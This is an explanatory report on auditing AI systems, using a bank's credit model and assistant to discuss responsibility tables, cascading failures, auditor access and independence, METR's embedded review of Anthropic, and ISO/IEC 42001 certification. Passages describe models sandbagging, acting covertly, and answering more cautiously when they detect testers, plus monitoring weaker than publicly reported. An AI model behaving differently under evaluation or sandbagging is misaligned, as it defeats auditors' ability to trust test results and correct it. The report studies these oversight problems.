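Handovers also happen within a company. The three lines model, which is common in banking, divides the work of managing risk. The first line is the people who run the work and manage its risks, such as a bank's lending and data-science teams. The second line supports and challenges them, and usually includes risk management and compliance. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board instead of to management.

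In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should adopt the three lines of defense model, with research leads and product managers as the first line. Schuett expects the model to expose risks that nobody manages, for example because two teams each assume the other is managing them. Internal auditors could also discover that a procedure doesn't work in practice, and they would give the board a source of information other than the executives it is supposed to oversee.

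The idea has since appeared in EU policy. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, developers should allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These correspond closely to a board and the three lines.

Many companies use the model, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it, though the figure excludes people who had never heard of it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns only internal audit and comes from a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units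 did, though risk may not actually have fallen as they perceived.

Critics say the model gives a false sense of security. Schuett quotes one summary of the complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The lines can also become silos. The second line may see only what the first chooses to show it, and may lack the expertise to ask for more. Schuett agrees that these are weaknesses but thinks the result depends mainly on how a company applies the model.

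That is a fair defence, but it makes the model hard to prove wrong, because people can always blame a failure on poor application. The model is also limited for a shared system because it organises only one company. The bank could have three excellent lines and still not learn that its cloud firm had started recording conversations.

### What practitioners say about divided departments

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Their employers all used AI in their core business and ranged from a firm with 10 to 50 staff to one with more than 100,000. Ten participants described siloed departments and gaps in communication, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith". Participants felt that even visiting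 a supplier's site couldn't fully establish whether its governance was sound.

Some departments didn't want responsibility for AI compliance, which they saw as paperwork that distracted from their main work. Technical staff tended to talk about weaknesses in the system, while non-technical staff thought accountability belonged to outside suppliers or the compliance department. Three participants mentioned AI councils or steering committees with members from several departments. These can help people share information, but if the whole committee is responsible for a decision, it is again hard to hold any one person accountable (the problem of many hands).

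The interviews show how silos appear to people who work in them, but not how common silos are. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks, and none of the participants was a machine-learning engineer.

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 AI practitioners what happened after they found a problem with fairness, privacy, security or transparency. Twenty-three completed a survey and 11 gave interviews based on the same questions. Twelve said their team had dealt with the problem, and five said a third party had. The other 17, half the sample, said they had not fixed it.

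Divided departments don't seem to be the main reason that faults go unrepaired. Of the 12 responses about what had prevented a repair, seven mentioned the time it would take and six a likely loss of performance. Nobody said that the team had no idea how to solve the problem. This is some evidence against the claim that the hardest problems lie at interfaces, since a team may know how to repair a fault but leave it because the repair would take too long or reduce performance too much. However, practitioners rarely addressed these properties when they deployed a system, and deployment is often when another team or company takes over.

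### Why separate passes do not add up

Suppose the assistant has five components: a login check, a search of the bank's documents, the language model, a safety filter and the software that carries out requests. Each works 99% of the time, and a request succeeds only if all five work. If their faults are independent, the chance of success is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. If each component came from a different supplier, every supplier could report a 1% failure rate while nearly 5% of customers' requests failed.

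If the faults aren't independent, this changes less than one might expect. As long as each component still works 99% of the time in actual use, the assistant succeeds between 95% of the time (if no two faults ever coincide) and 99% of the time (if they always do).

The calculation fails when one component changes the conditions in which another works. The safety filter's 99% figure came from tests on the kind of text the language model wrote at the time. If an update makes the model write differently, that figure no longer describes the filter and can't be used in a calculation for the whole assistant.

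Schnurr describes a hospital with linked AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds an alarm sooner for those the first labelled high-risk. The vendor of the risk estimator then releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update stays within the vendor's approved plan for changes, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification.

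In a hypothetical case, the ward monitor detects 95% of deteriorating patients with a high-risk label and 80% of those with a low-risk label. Before the update, 70 of every 100 patients who later deteriorated had the high-risk label, so the monitor detected 0.95 × 70 + 0.80 × 30 = 90.5 of them. The update corrects a tendency to overestimate risk in old age, so only 40 of the 100 now have that label. The monitor now detects 0.95 × 40 + 0.80 × 60 = 86 and misses 14 instead of 9.5, although the monitor itself has not changed and the risk estimator has improved.

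*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls such a build-up of interactions a cascade. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot then responds as if there were a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report about someone who was briefly stressed.

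A model audit would miss this. An audit of the finished chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report, but not which component to change or which company should change it. Neumann and Singh propose tracing data through each connection between components. Their paper uses illustrative examples and reports no experiment, so it can't show how often cascades cause harm.

An auditor can look for the cause by restoring one component at a time to its earlier version and rerunning a failed request. If two changes cause the fault only together, the auditor may have to test every combination of old and new versions, which takes 2⁵ = 32 tests for five components and 1,024 for ten. These tests also require the old versions. If the language-model company has withdrawn its previous model, the bank may never find out what went wrong, so the contract should require the company to keep that model available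 for a period after each update.

### A responsibility table for the bank

The bank should name one person to answer for each duty, even when a supplier does most of the work, so that someone at the bank has to notice when the supplier fails. The supplier is still answerable for its failures.

| Duty | Who answers for it at the bank | What others must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a new version of the credit model | Ana Ribeiro, head of retail lending | Data science, privacy and security retest it | Signed results dated before the release |
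| Approve each new use of the assistant | Head of digital banking | Legal compares the use with the supplier's terms | The approved list, checked against a sample of conversations |
| Retest the assistant when the language model changes | Head of digital banking | The language-model company gives notice and keeps the old version available | Dates of notices and tests |
| Turn off part of the assistant at any hour | Incident lead on duty | The cloud firm and security team keep the switches working | The record of the last drill |
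| Obtain logs after an incident and delete them on time | Head of privacy | The cloud firm supplies and deletes them | A timed request, and a search for expired data |
| Warn customers and notify authorities | Head of legal | Both suppliers provide the facts | Notices drafted during the last drill |
| Check the duties above | Head of internal audit | The board acts on serious findings | Findings and proof of repair |

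Each person needs a deputy, and the auditor should ask each of them separately what they answer for. If two people claim the same duty, or nobody claims it, the table doesn't describe how the bank works. Schuett notes that a legal team belongs to the second line only while it advises, and moves to the first when it is responsible for ensuring compliance. The heads of legal and privacy make decisions under this table, so their teams can't independently check those decisions.

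### Tracing one invented incident

The auditor can test the table by staging an incident and following it through every handover. With permission from one senior person at each company, she has an engineer set up a test card so that the assistant says it has blocked the card when it hasn't. She then calls the bank as an ordinary customer to complain, giving the time, the account, the assistant's exact words and a payment that went through afterwards.

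At each handover, she records how long the message waited before someone accepted it, how long the work took and how many of the four facts arrived. The results might look like this, with each step starting when the one before it ends:

| Handover | Wait | Work | Facts that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to telephone staff | 5 min | 10 min | 4 |
| Telephone staff to the incident lead, who turns off card blocking in the assistant and sends customers to the telephone line | 1 h 50 min | 15 min | 3 |
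| Incident lead to the cloud firm, for logs | 4 h | 30 min | 3 |
| Incident lead to the language-model company, for recent changes | 22 h | 2 h | 2 |
| Language-model company to the bank's data-science team, for a retest | 1 h | 3 h | 2 |

The whole process took 34 hours and 50 minutes, and for almost 29 of those hours the message was waiting for someone to accept it. The longest wait was at the language-model company, but it wasn't the most dangerous. New customers could receive a false confirmation until the incident lead turned off card blocking, 2 hours and 20 minutes after the call began. If the bank had set a 30-minute limit, a delay between two of its own teams would have caused it to miss that limit.

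Customers who had already received a false confirmation were in danger for longer, because the bank couldn't identify them until the logs arrived, 6 hours and 50 minutes after the call began. The bank should therefore give its telephone staff a direct line to the incident lead and agree a deadline for logs with the cloud firm before it presses the language-model company for faster answers.

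## Access, independence and how much confidence an audit earns

The auditor who staged the card incident could time every handover because all three companies had agreed to it. If the language-model company had refused, she could have reported that its answer took 24 hours, but not that 22 of those hours were spent waiting for someone to accept the request. What a company shows an auditor limits what she can honestly conclude. Her readers also need to know who chose her, who pays her and whether anything has changed since she looked.

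### What each kind of access supports

Outside auditors have often had only black-box access, which lets them see a model's inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for white-box and outside-the-box access as well. White-box access lets an auditor inspect and alter the model's internal settings. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Casper later co-wrote the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Its list of evidence also includes staff interviews, meeting notes, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power.

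Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the assistant's language model could help a criminal write messages that impersonate the bank. With black-box access, she makes 1,000 requests for such messages and the model refuses them all. The rule the bank applied to its new filter (3 divided by the number of tests) lets her be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than 0.3% of requests like hers, but criminals will look for other kinds of request.

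With white-box access, the auditor could retrain a copy of the model so that it stops refusing. If the copy then writes excellent fraudulent messages, the original had the ability too, and its refusals were the only barrier. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions without safeguards because these show the worst case if the safeguards fail. The auditor could also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Grey-box access reveals only some of the model's internals.

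She couldn't learn from any of this whether the company had already received complaints about such messages and ignored them. To find out, she needs to see incident reports and talk to the people who read them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks people matter most. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. He also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, which would be expensive because so few people have the skills.

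If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The audit report should also list what the auditor couldn't examine and why. Otherwise, if the report doesn't mention the company's training data, a reader may assume the auditor found nothing wrong with it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade the confidence an audit supports. The grade describes the evidence, so an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are rough estimates.

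| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor examines | What she takes on trust | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One system's inputs and outputs, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and practice that differs from the documents |
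| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Her samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Problems in areas she didn't sample, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, and hardware that someone tampered with before delivery |
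| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, including chips and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The largest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the lower two levels look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, while those at the higher two also try to rule out lies. The wider scope also matters. An AAL-1 audit of a released product would not have covered the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the model if she had sampled the cybersecurity tests, and an AAL-3 audit would have included it from the start.

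Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors could already perform AAL-1 audits, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. To rule out a secret training run, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for nearly all the company's computing power, and nobody has a reliable way to do this yet. AAL-4 also requires proof that the chips and logs are genuine, which may mean destroying sample chips to inspect them. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers.

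A single grade can't describe every audit well, because the levels combine how much of the company an auditor examines with how closely. A team might spend months studying internal data on one question and never open the security records. The grade is therefore of little use without the statement of scope.

### Checking secrets without handing them over

Companies have some good reasons to limit auditors' access. A thief who obtains a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and training data may contain personal records. The simplest solution is for auditors to work on the company's premises or on laptops it monitors. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", where a separate team studies confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the information could distort.

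A company can also divide its secrets among several auditors, which limits what any one of them could leak. But if one auditor sees the model and another sees the incident reports, neither may notice a contradiction between the two, so the lead auditor needs enough access to compare the findings.

A secure enclave protects both the company and the auditor. It is a sealed area of a chip that runs agreed software on data that people outside it can't read. The company can't see the auditor's test questions, so it can't train its model to pass them, and the auditor can't see the model's settings. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on NVIDIA chips, though only with small systems not used in production. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

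A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. It convinces someone that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the secret numbers in it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present a framework for organising such proofs and apply it to an audit of financial risk. At the bank, an audit of this kind might work as follows:

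1. The bank and the auditor agree on the claim to prove, for example that the approved credit model produced a particular applicant's score.
2. The bank commits to the approved model by giving the auditor a code calculated from its settings. It can't change the settings later without changing the code.
3. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit, C. Some steps don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so the software uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs for them.
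4. The bank generates a proof that it knows secret settings w for which C(x, w) = y, where x is the applicant's data and y is her score.
5. The auditor's computer checks the proof without learning w.

A model with two settings shows why the commitment matters. Suppose the applicant's data is (3, 5), the secret settings are (2, 3) and her score is 2 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 21. A proof that the bank knows some settings that give 21 would be worthless, because (7, 0) also gives 21. The circuit must also check that the settings match the bank's earlier code. The proof reveals nothing else about the settings, but the scores might. An auditor who learns that another applicant with data (1, 4) scored 14 can solve the two equations and recover both settings.

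The proof shows only that the approved model produced this score from this data. The applicant's recorded income could still be wrong, the model could be unfair, or the loan officer might not have followed the score. Someone also has to confirm that the circuit represents the agreed claim. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat the proofs as evidence and leave the auditor to judge legal compliance.

The bank could also use the approved model when it expects a request for proof and another model the rest of the time. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests. To detect this, the bank could be required to commit to each decision as it makes it, and the auditor could then demand proofs for a random sample. If the bank had used another model for 2% of its decisions, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. If it had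 done so for 0.1%, the chance would be only about 18%.

These methods suit the credit model better than they suit the assistant. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework on models for tabular data and on a fairly small image classifier, and found that the work of organising the proofs stayed stable as models grew. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, they cite a method that needs less computation but relies on several parties who promise not to collude. It still took 22.1 seconds per token, so a 100-token answer would take about 37 minutes.

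### Who pays the auditor and who appoints her

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, but an auditor may still soften findings in the hope of another contract. Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron are an extreme example. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need total annual fees of about $6.7 million to stay within the 15% limit, or $10 million for the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI because there are few possible clients.

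They also propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, and that audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. In January they called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

Governments could carry out the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, and where the evidence was sensitive or expensive to check. In aviation, for example, they help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio equipment, private auditors collect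 and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle most governance audits, security audits and black-box tests. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well those arrangements work, so its recommendations could copy one that fails. AISI's July test also shows that a public body can itself cause an incident.

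Auditors also need oversight. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that more audit standards can do harm if they contradict each other and nobody follows them. They want a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal.

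A board would have to agree on methods before it could enforce them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A board set up now could standardise how auditors disclose conflicts of interest and report what they saw, but it could offer much less guidance on how to test for that kind of risk.

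### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could verify the slowdown, and he committed Anthropic to providing this access immediately. The evaluators would see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see and could publish their findings.

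Chiodo called this "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators with a desk and a badge will go to Friday drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, and a desk in the building is a good way to get it. A company could keep that access and reduce the risk of capture by rotating the evaluators and having one of their colleagues who never works at the company sign the conclusions.

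Amodei also reserved Anthropic's right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but said it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact in a first proposal reveals the company's real intentions. Edwards expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's commitment protects unfavourable conclusions, but Anthropic could still redact the evidence a sceptical reader would need to believe them.

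Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun this work. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication and may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

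Amodei and Anthropic both compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. The point about authority seems right, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners, and METR has no power to order a change.

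Capture is harder to judge. METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and not all of its findings have been favourable. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that a February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) expected at the time that Anthropic would revise the public version. This counts against the idea that METR only reviews Anthropic favourably, although outsiders cannot tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher.

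Preparing for outside scrutiny has also exposed a gap in a company's own search. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from a search of about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so an outsider would have good reason to recheck a sample.

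### METR's October review

A METR review published on 20 October shows how access, confidence and redaction interact. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. They began the review before the new arrangement and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would also have tested a model. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

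Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on the claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that known faults would do little harm, that severe unknown faults are unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

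How much trust a favourable conclusion deserves depends heavily on how often the review would miss a high risk. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that the risk is high, and that a review reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the review would also report "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" report should reduce the reader's suspicion only to about 14%. If it would make that mistake 10% of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 3%.

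The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, whatever Anthropic's reasons for withholding the examples. The reviewers could report this without disclosing the examples, and any redaction agreement should probably allow at least that.

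Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. But under such terms readers never see a review that a company vetoes, so the published reviews may look more favourable than the full set. The October terms for embedded evaluators remove that problem, at least as written.

### What the embedded evaluators could publish

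The embedded team published its first results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

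METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That could be a safety reason, given Amodei's call for a slowdown, but any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors. Edwards's prediction looks fairly good so far.

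The private version of Anthropic's August report gives an idea of what readers of a public version can miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

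With this deeper access, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The embedded evaluators could therefore publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, as Amodei had promised, but outsiders couldn't check most of the reasoning behind it. Cotra also argues that researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine.

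### Models that treat auditors differently

An auditor with complete access to a model may still draw the wrong conclusions if the model behaves differently for her. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious, and reasoning longer and more critical, when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

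A small difference can matter when the fault is rare. Suppose the bank's assistant leaks another customer's data in 3% of difficult conversations when the user appears to be a tester, and in 6% of the same conversations when the user appears to be a customer. The difference is only 3 percentage points, but customers face twice the risk that the test suggests. The auditor would need about 745 conversations under each identity to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

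Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when nothing suggests a test. Steinhardt replies that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. The bank can combine the two approaches by testing the assistant from ordinary customer accounts, with ordinary spelling mistakes and account histories, and comparing the results with a sample of past conversations that the privacy team has approved for this use. But hiding the tester's identity removes only one clue, and a model may still suspect a test for other reasons, as Mythos 5 did.

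### When a conclusion should expire

METR's October review appeared 97 days after the July date that the assessment covered, nearly as long as the 110-day average gap between major frontier releases that Gomez and colleagues report. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so a sufficiently capable new model would remove that reason even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. Anthropic's own report lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

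Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them fails. Information security certificates already require companies to maintain their controls, and an aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. AI auditors haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. Auditors would never finish if every small update triggered one, but a new tool or a loosened filter could make a conclusion false between major releases.

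The bank can choose separate conditions for each conclusion:

| Conclusion | When it lapses |
|---|---|
| The credit model stays within the bank's 4-point fairness limit | Staff retrain the model or change the cut-off for approval, the mix of applicants shifts noticeably, or six months pass |
| The assistant doesn't reveal one customer's balance to another | The language-model company changes the model or its hidden instructions, the bank adds a tool, or someone reports a new kind of attack |
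| The incident lead can switch off part of the assistant within 30 minutes | The cloud firm changes the switches, the duty roster changes, or six months pass without a drill |

An expiry date is easy to enforce, but most of these events happen at other companies. The conclusion about customers' balances could lapse because of an update that the language-model company considers too small to mention. Contracts should require notice of such changes, but the bank also needs its own way to detect them. It could, for example, send the assistant the same 200 test messages every night and compare the answers with those from the day of the audit. If the answers differ by more than they normally vary from one night to the next, the bank withdraws the conclusion until the auditor has repeated her test.

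## Standards and voluntary frameworks for AI audits

Standards and voluntary frameworks provide shared rules for audits. A bank can set its own conditions for withdrawing an audit conclusion, but a business choosing between two banks can compare their audits only if both followed the same rules. Some standards and frameworks lead to a certificate, while others help an organisation or its auditor decide what to examine. None is compulsory in itself, but a law can give a standard legal weight by referring to it.

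### An AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, records and review cycles an organisation uses to control its AI work. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it. The bank could include the credit model, the assistant or both in its management system, and would have to determine its role for each.

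Some of the criteria come from the standard and some from the bank. The standard requires the bank to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. But the bank decides which risks are acceptable. It then chooses controls, or measures to limit risk, and compares them with a reference list in an annex to make sure it hasn't overlooked any. The bank lists the controls it needs in a statement of applicability and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. Managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

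ISO/IEC deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes because the same standard has to suit a bank, a hospital and a two-person software firm. It lets organisations combine the standard with other frameworks and their own experience. As a result, two certified banks may tolerate very different error rates.

Under the standard, an organisation should have processes for managing suppliers and partners. The standard is weaker on how properties such as security, safety, fairness and transparency affect one another. It lists these among the concerns to manage, but doesn't require anyone to test whether improving one has weakened another.

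### Who certifies, and who checks the certifiers

ISO and IEC write standards but leave certification to other bodies, and accreditation bodies check whether those certifiers are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certifiers of AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and IEC (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can use it as a criterion. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the American accreditation body's requirements.

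India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) has turned both sets of rules into a checklist in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). To protect their independence, certifiers may not advise their AI clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource the certification work.

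The rules on competence are less demanding. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI, which may be part of those four, at least 24 hours of relevant training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. Until 2027, the leader of an AI audit can count three information security audits in place of three AI audits. One year of AI work is little preparation for judging whether the bank has tested a language model properly. The team can bring in technical experts, but they may only advise the auditors.

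Little public information exists on how many organisations hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's survey for 2024, reproduced by the certifier GlobalSTD in *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), counted 96,709 certificates for information security but did not include ISO/IEC 42001 among its 16 standards. In March 2026, BSI became the first certifier accredited for the AI standard by the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026). BSI also reported rapidly growing demand, but it has a commercial interest because it sells the certificates.

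### From application to surveillance audit

Suppose the bank wants a certificate that covers the assistant. It would go through these steps, which follow NABCB's checklist:

1. **Application.** The bank describes the scope it wants, its sites, the work it outsources and any consultants who helped it prepare. The certifier checks that it has the right people and calculates the length of the audit. The method is in ISO/IEC (2025), in a binding annex.
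2. **Access.** The bank reports anything it can't show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it can't audit the system adequately without this material, the audit can't take place until the two agree on access.
3. **Stage 1.** The auditors examine the design of the management system. The material usually includes the policy, the scope, the risk work, the statement of applicability and the main roles, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. They write a report, and the certifier decides whether the bank is ready to continue.
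4. **Stage 2.** The auditors interview staff, watch them work and sample records. They want to know whether the management system works and whether the bank follows its own policies.
5. **Corrections.** The bank analyses the cause of each nonconformity and proposes a repair. The certifier must verify the repair of a major one before granting the certificate, but needs only an acceptable plan for a minor one. If it can't verify a major repair within six months, it repeats stage 2.
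6. **Decision.** Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.
7. **Surveillance.** The auditors return each year to look at internal audits, earlier nonconformities, complaints and changes.

The certifier's auditors may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or recommend a specific solution. In the internal audit that Raji and colleagues describe, by contrast, auditors and engineers plan the repairs together. The ban is sensible for a certifier, which would otherwise have to assess its own advice when it returned a year later.

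If the certifier grants the certificate on 1 June 2027, the first surveillance audit has to take place by 1 June 2028 and the second in 2029. The bank then needs a full recertification audit before the certificate expires in 2030. At one major frontier release every 110 days, the language-model company could replace its model about three times between audits. The bank must tell the certifier without delay about changes that may affect its ability to meet the standard, such as new owners, key staff or major processes. A new version of the model might not count as such a change if the bank's own procedures stay the same.

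### Why a certificate doesn't show that a product is safe

Suppose the bank accepts false confirmations in up to 5% of the assistant's card-blocking requests. Managers approve the limit, staff test the assistant every month, and the latest result is 4%. This could all conform to ISO/IEC 42001. But if 60 customers use the assistant to block a stolen card in one night, it will wrongly tell two or three of them that the card is blocked.

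A good auditor would probably challenge that limit. The standard requires the bank to consider the consequences for individuals. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the auditors to judge whether the management system is effective and whether the bank has identified the controls it needs. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. But no clause sets a maximum rate of false confirmations, and the auditors don't have to test the assistant themselves. They also see only a sample of the records, and must remind the bank of this at the closing meeting.

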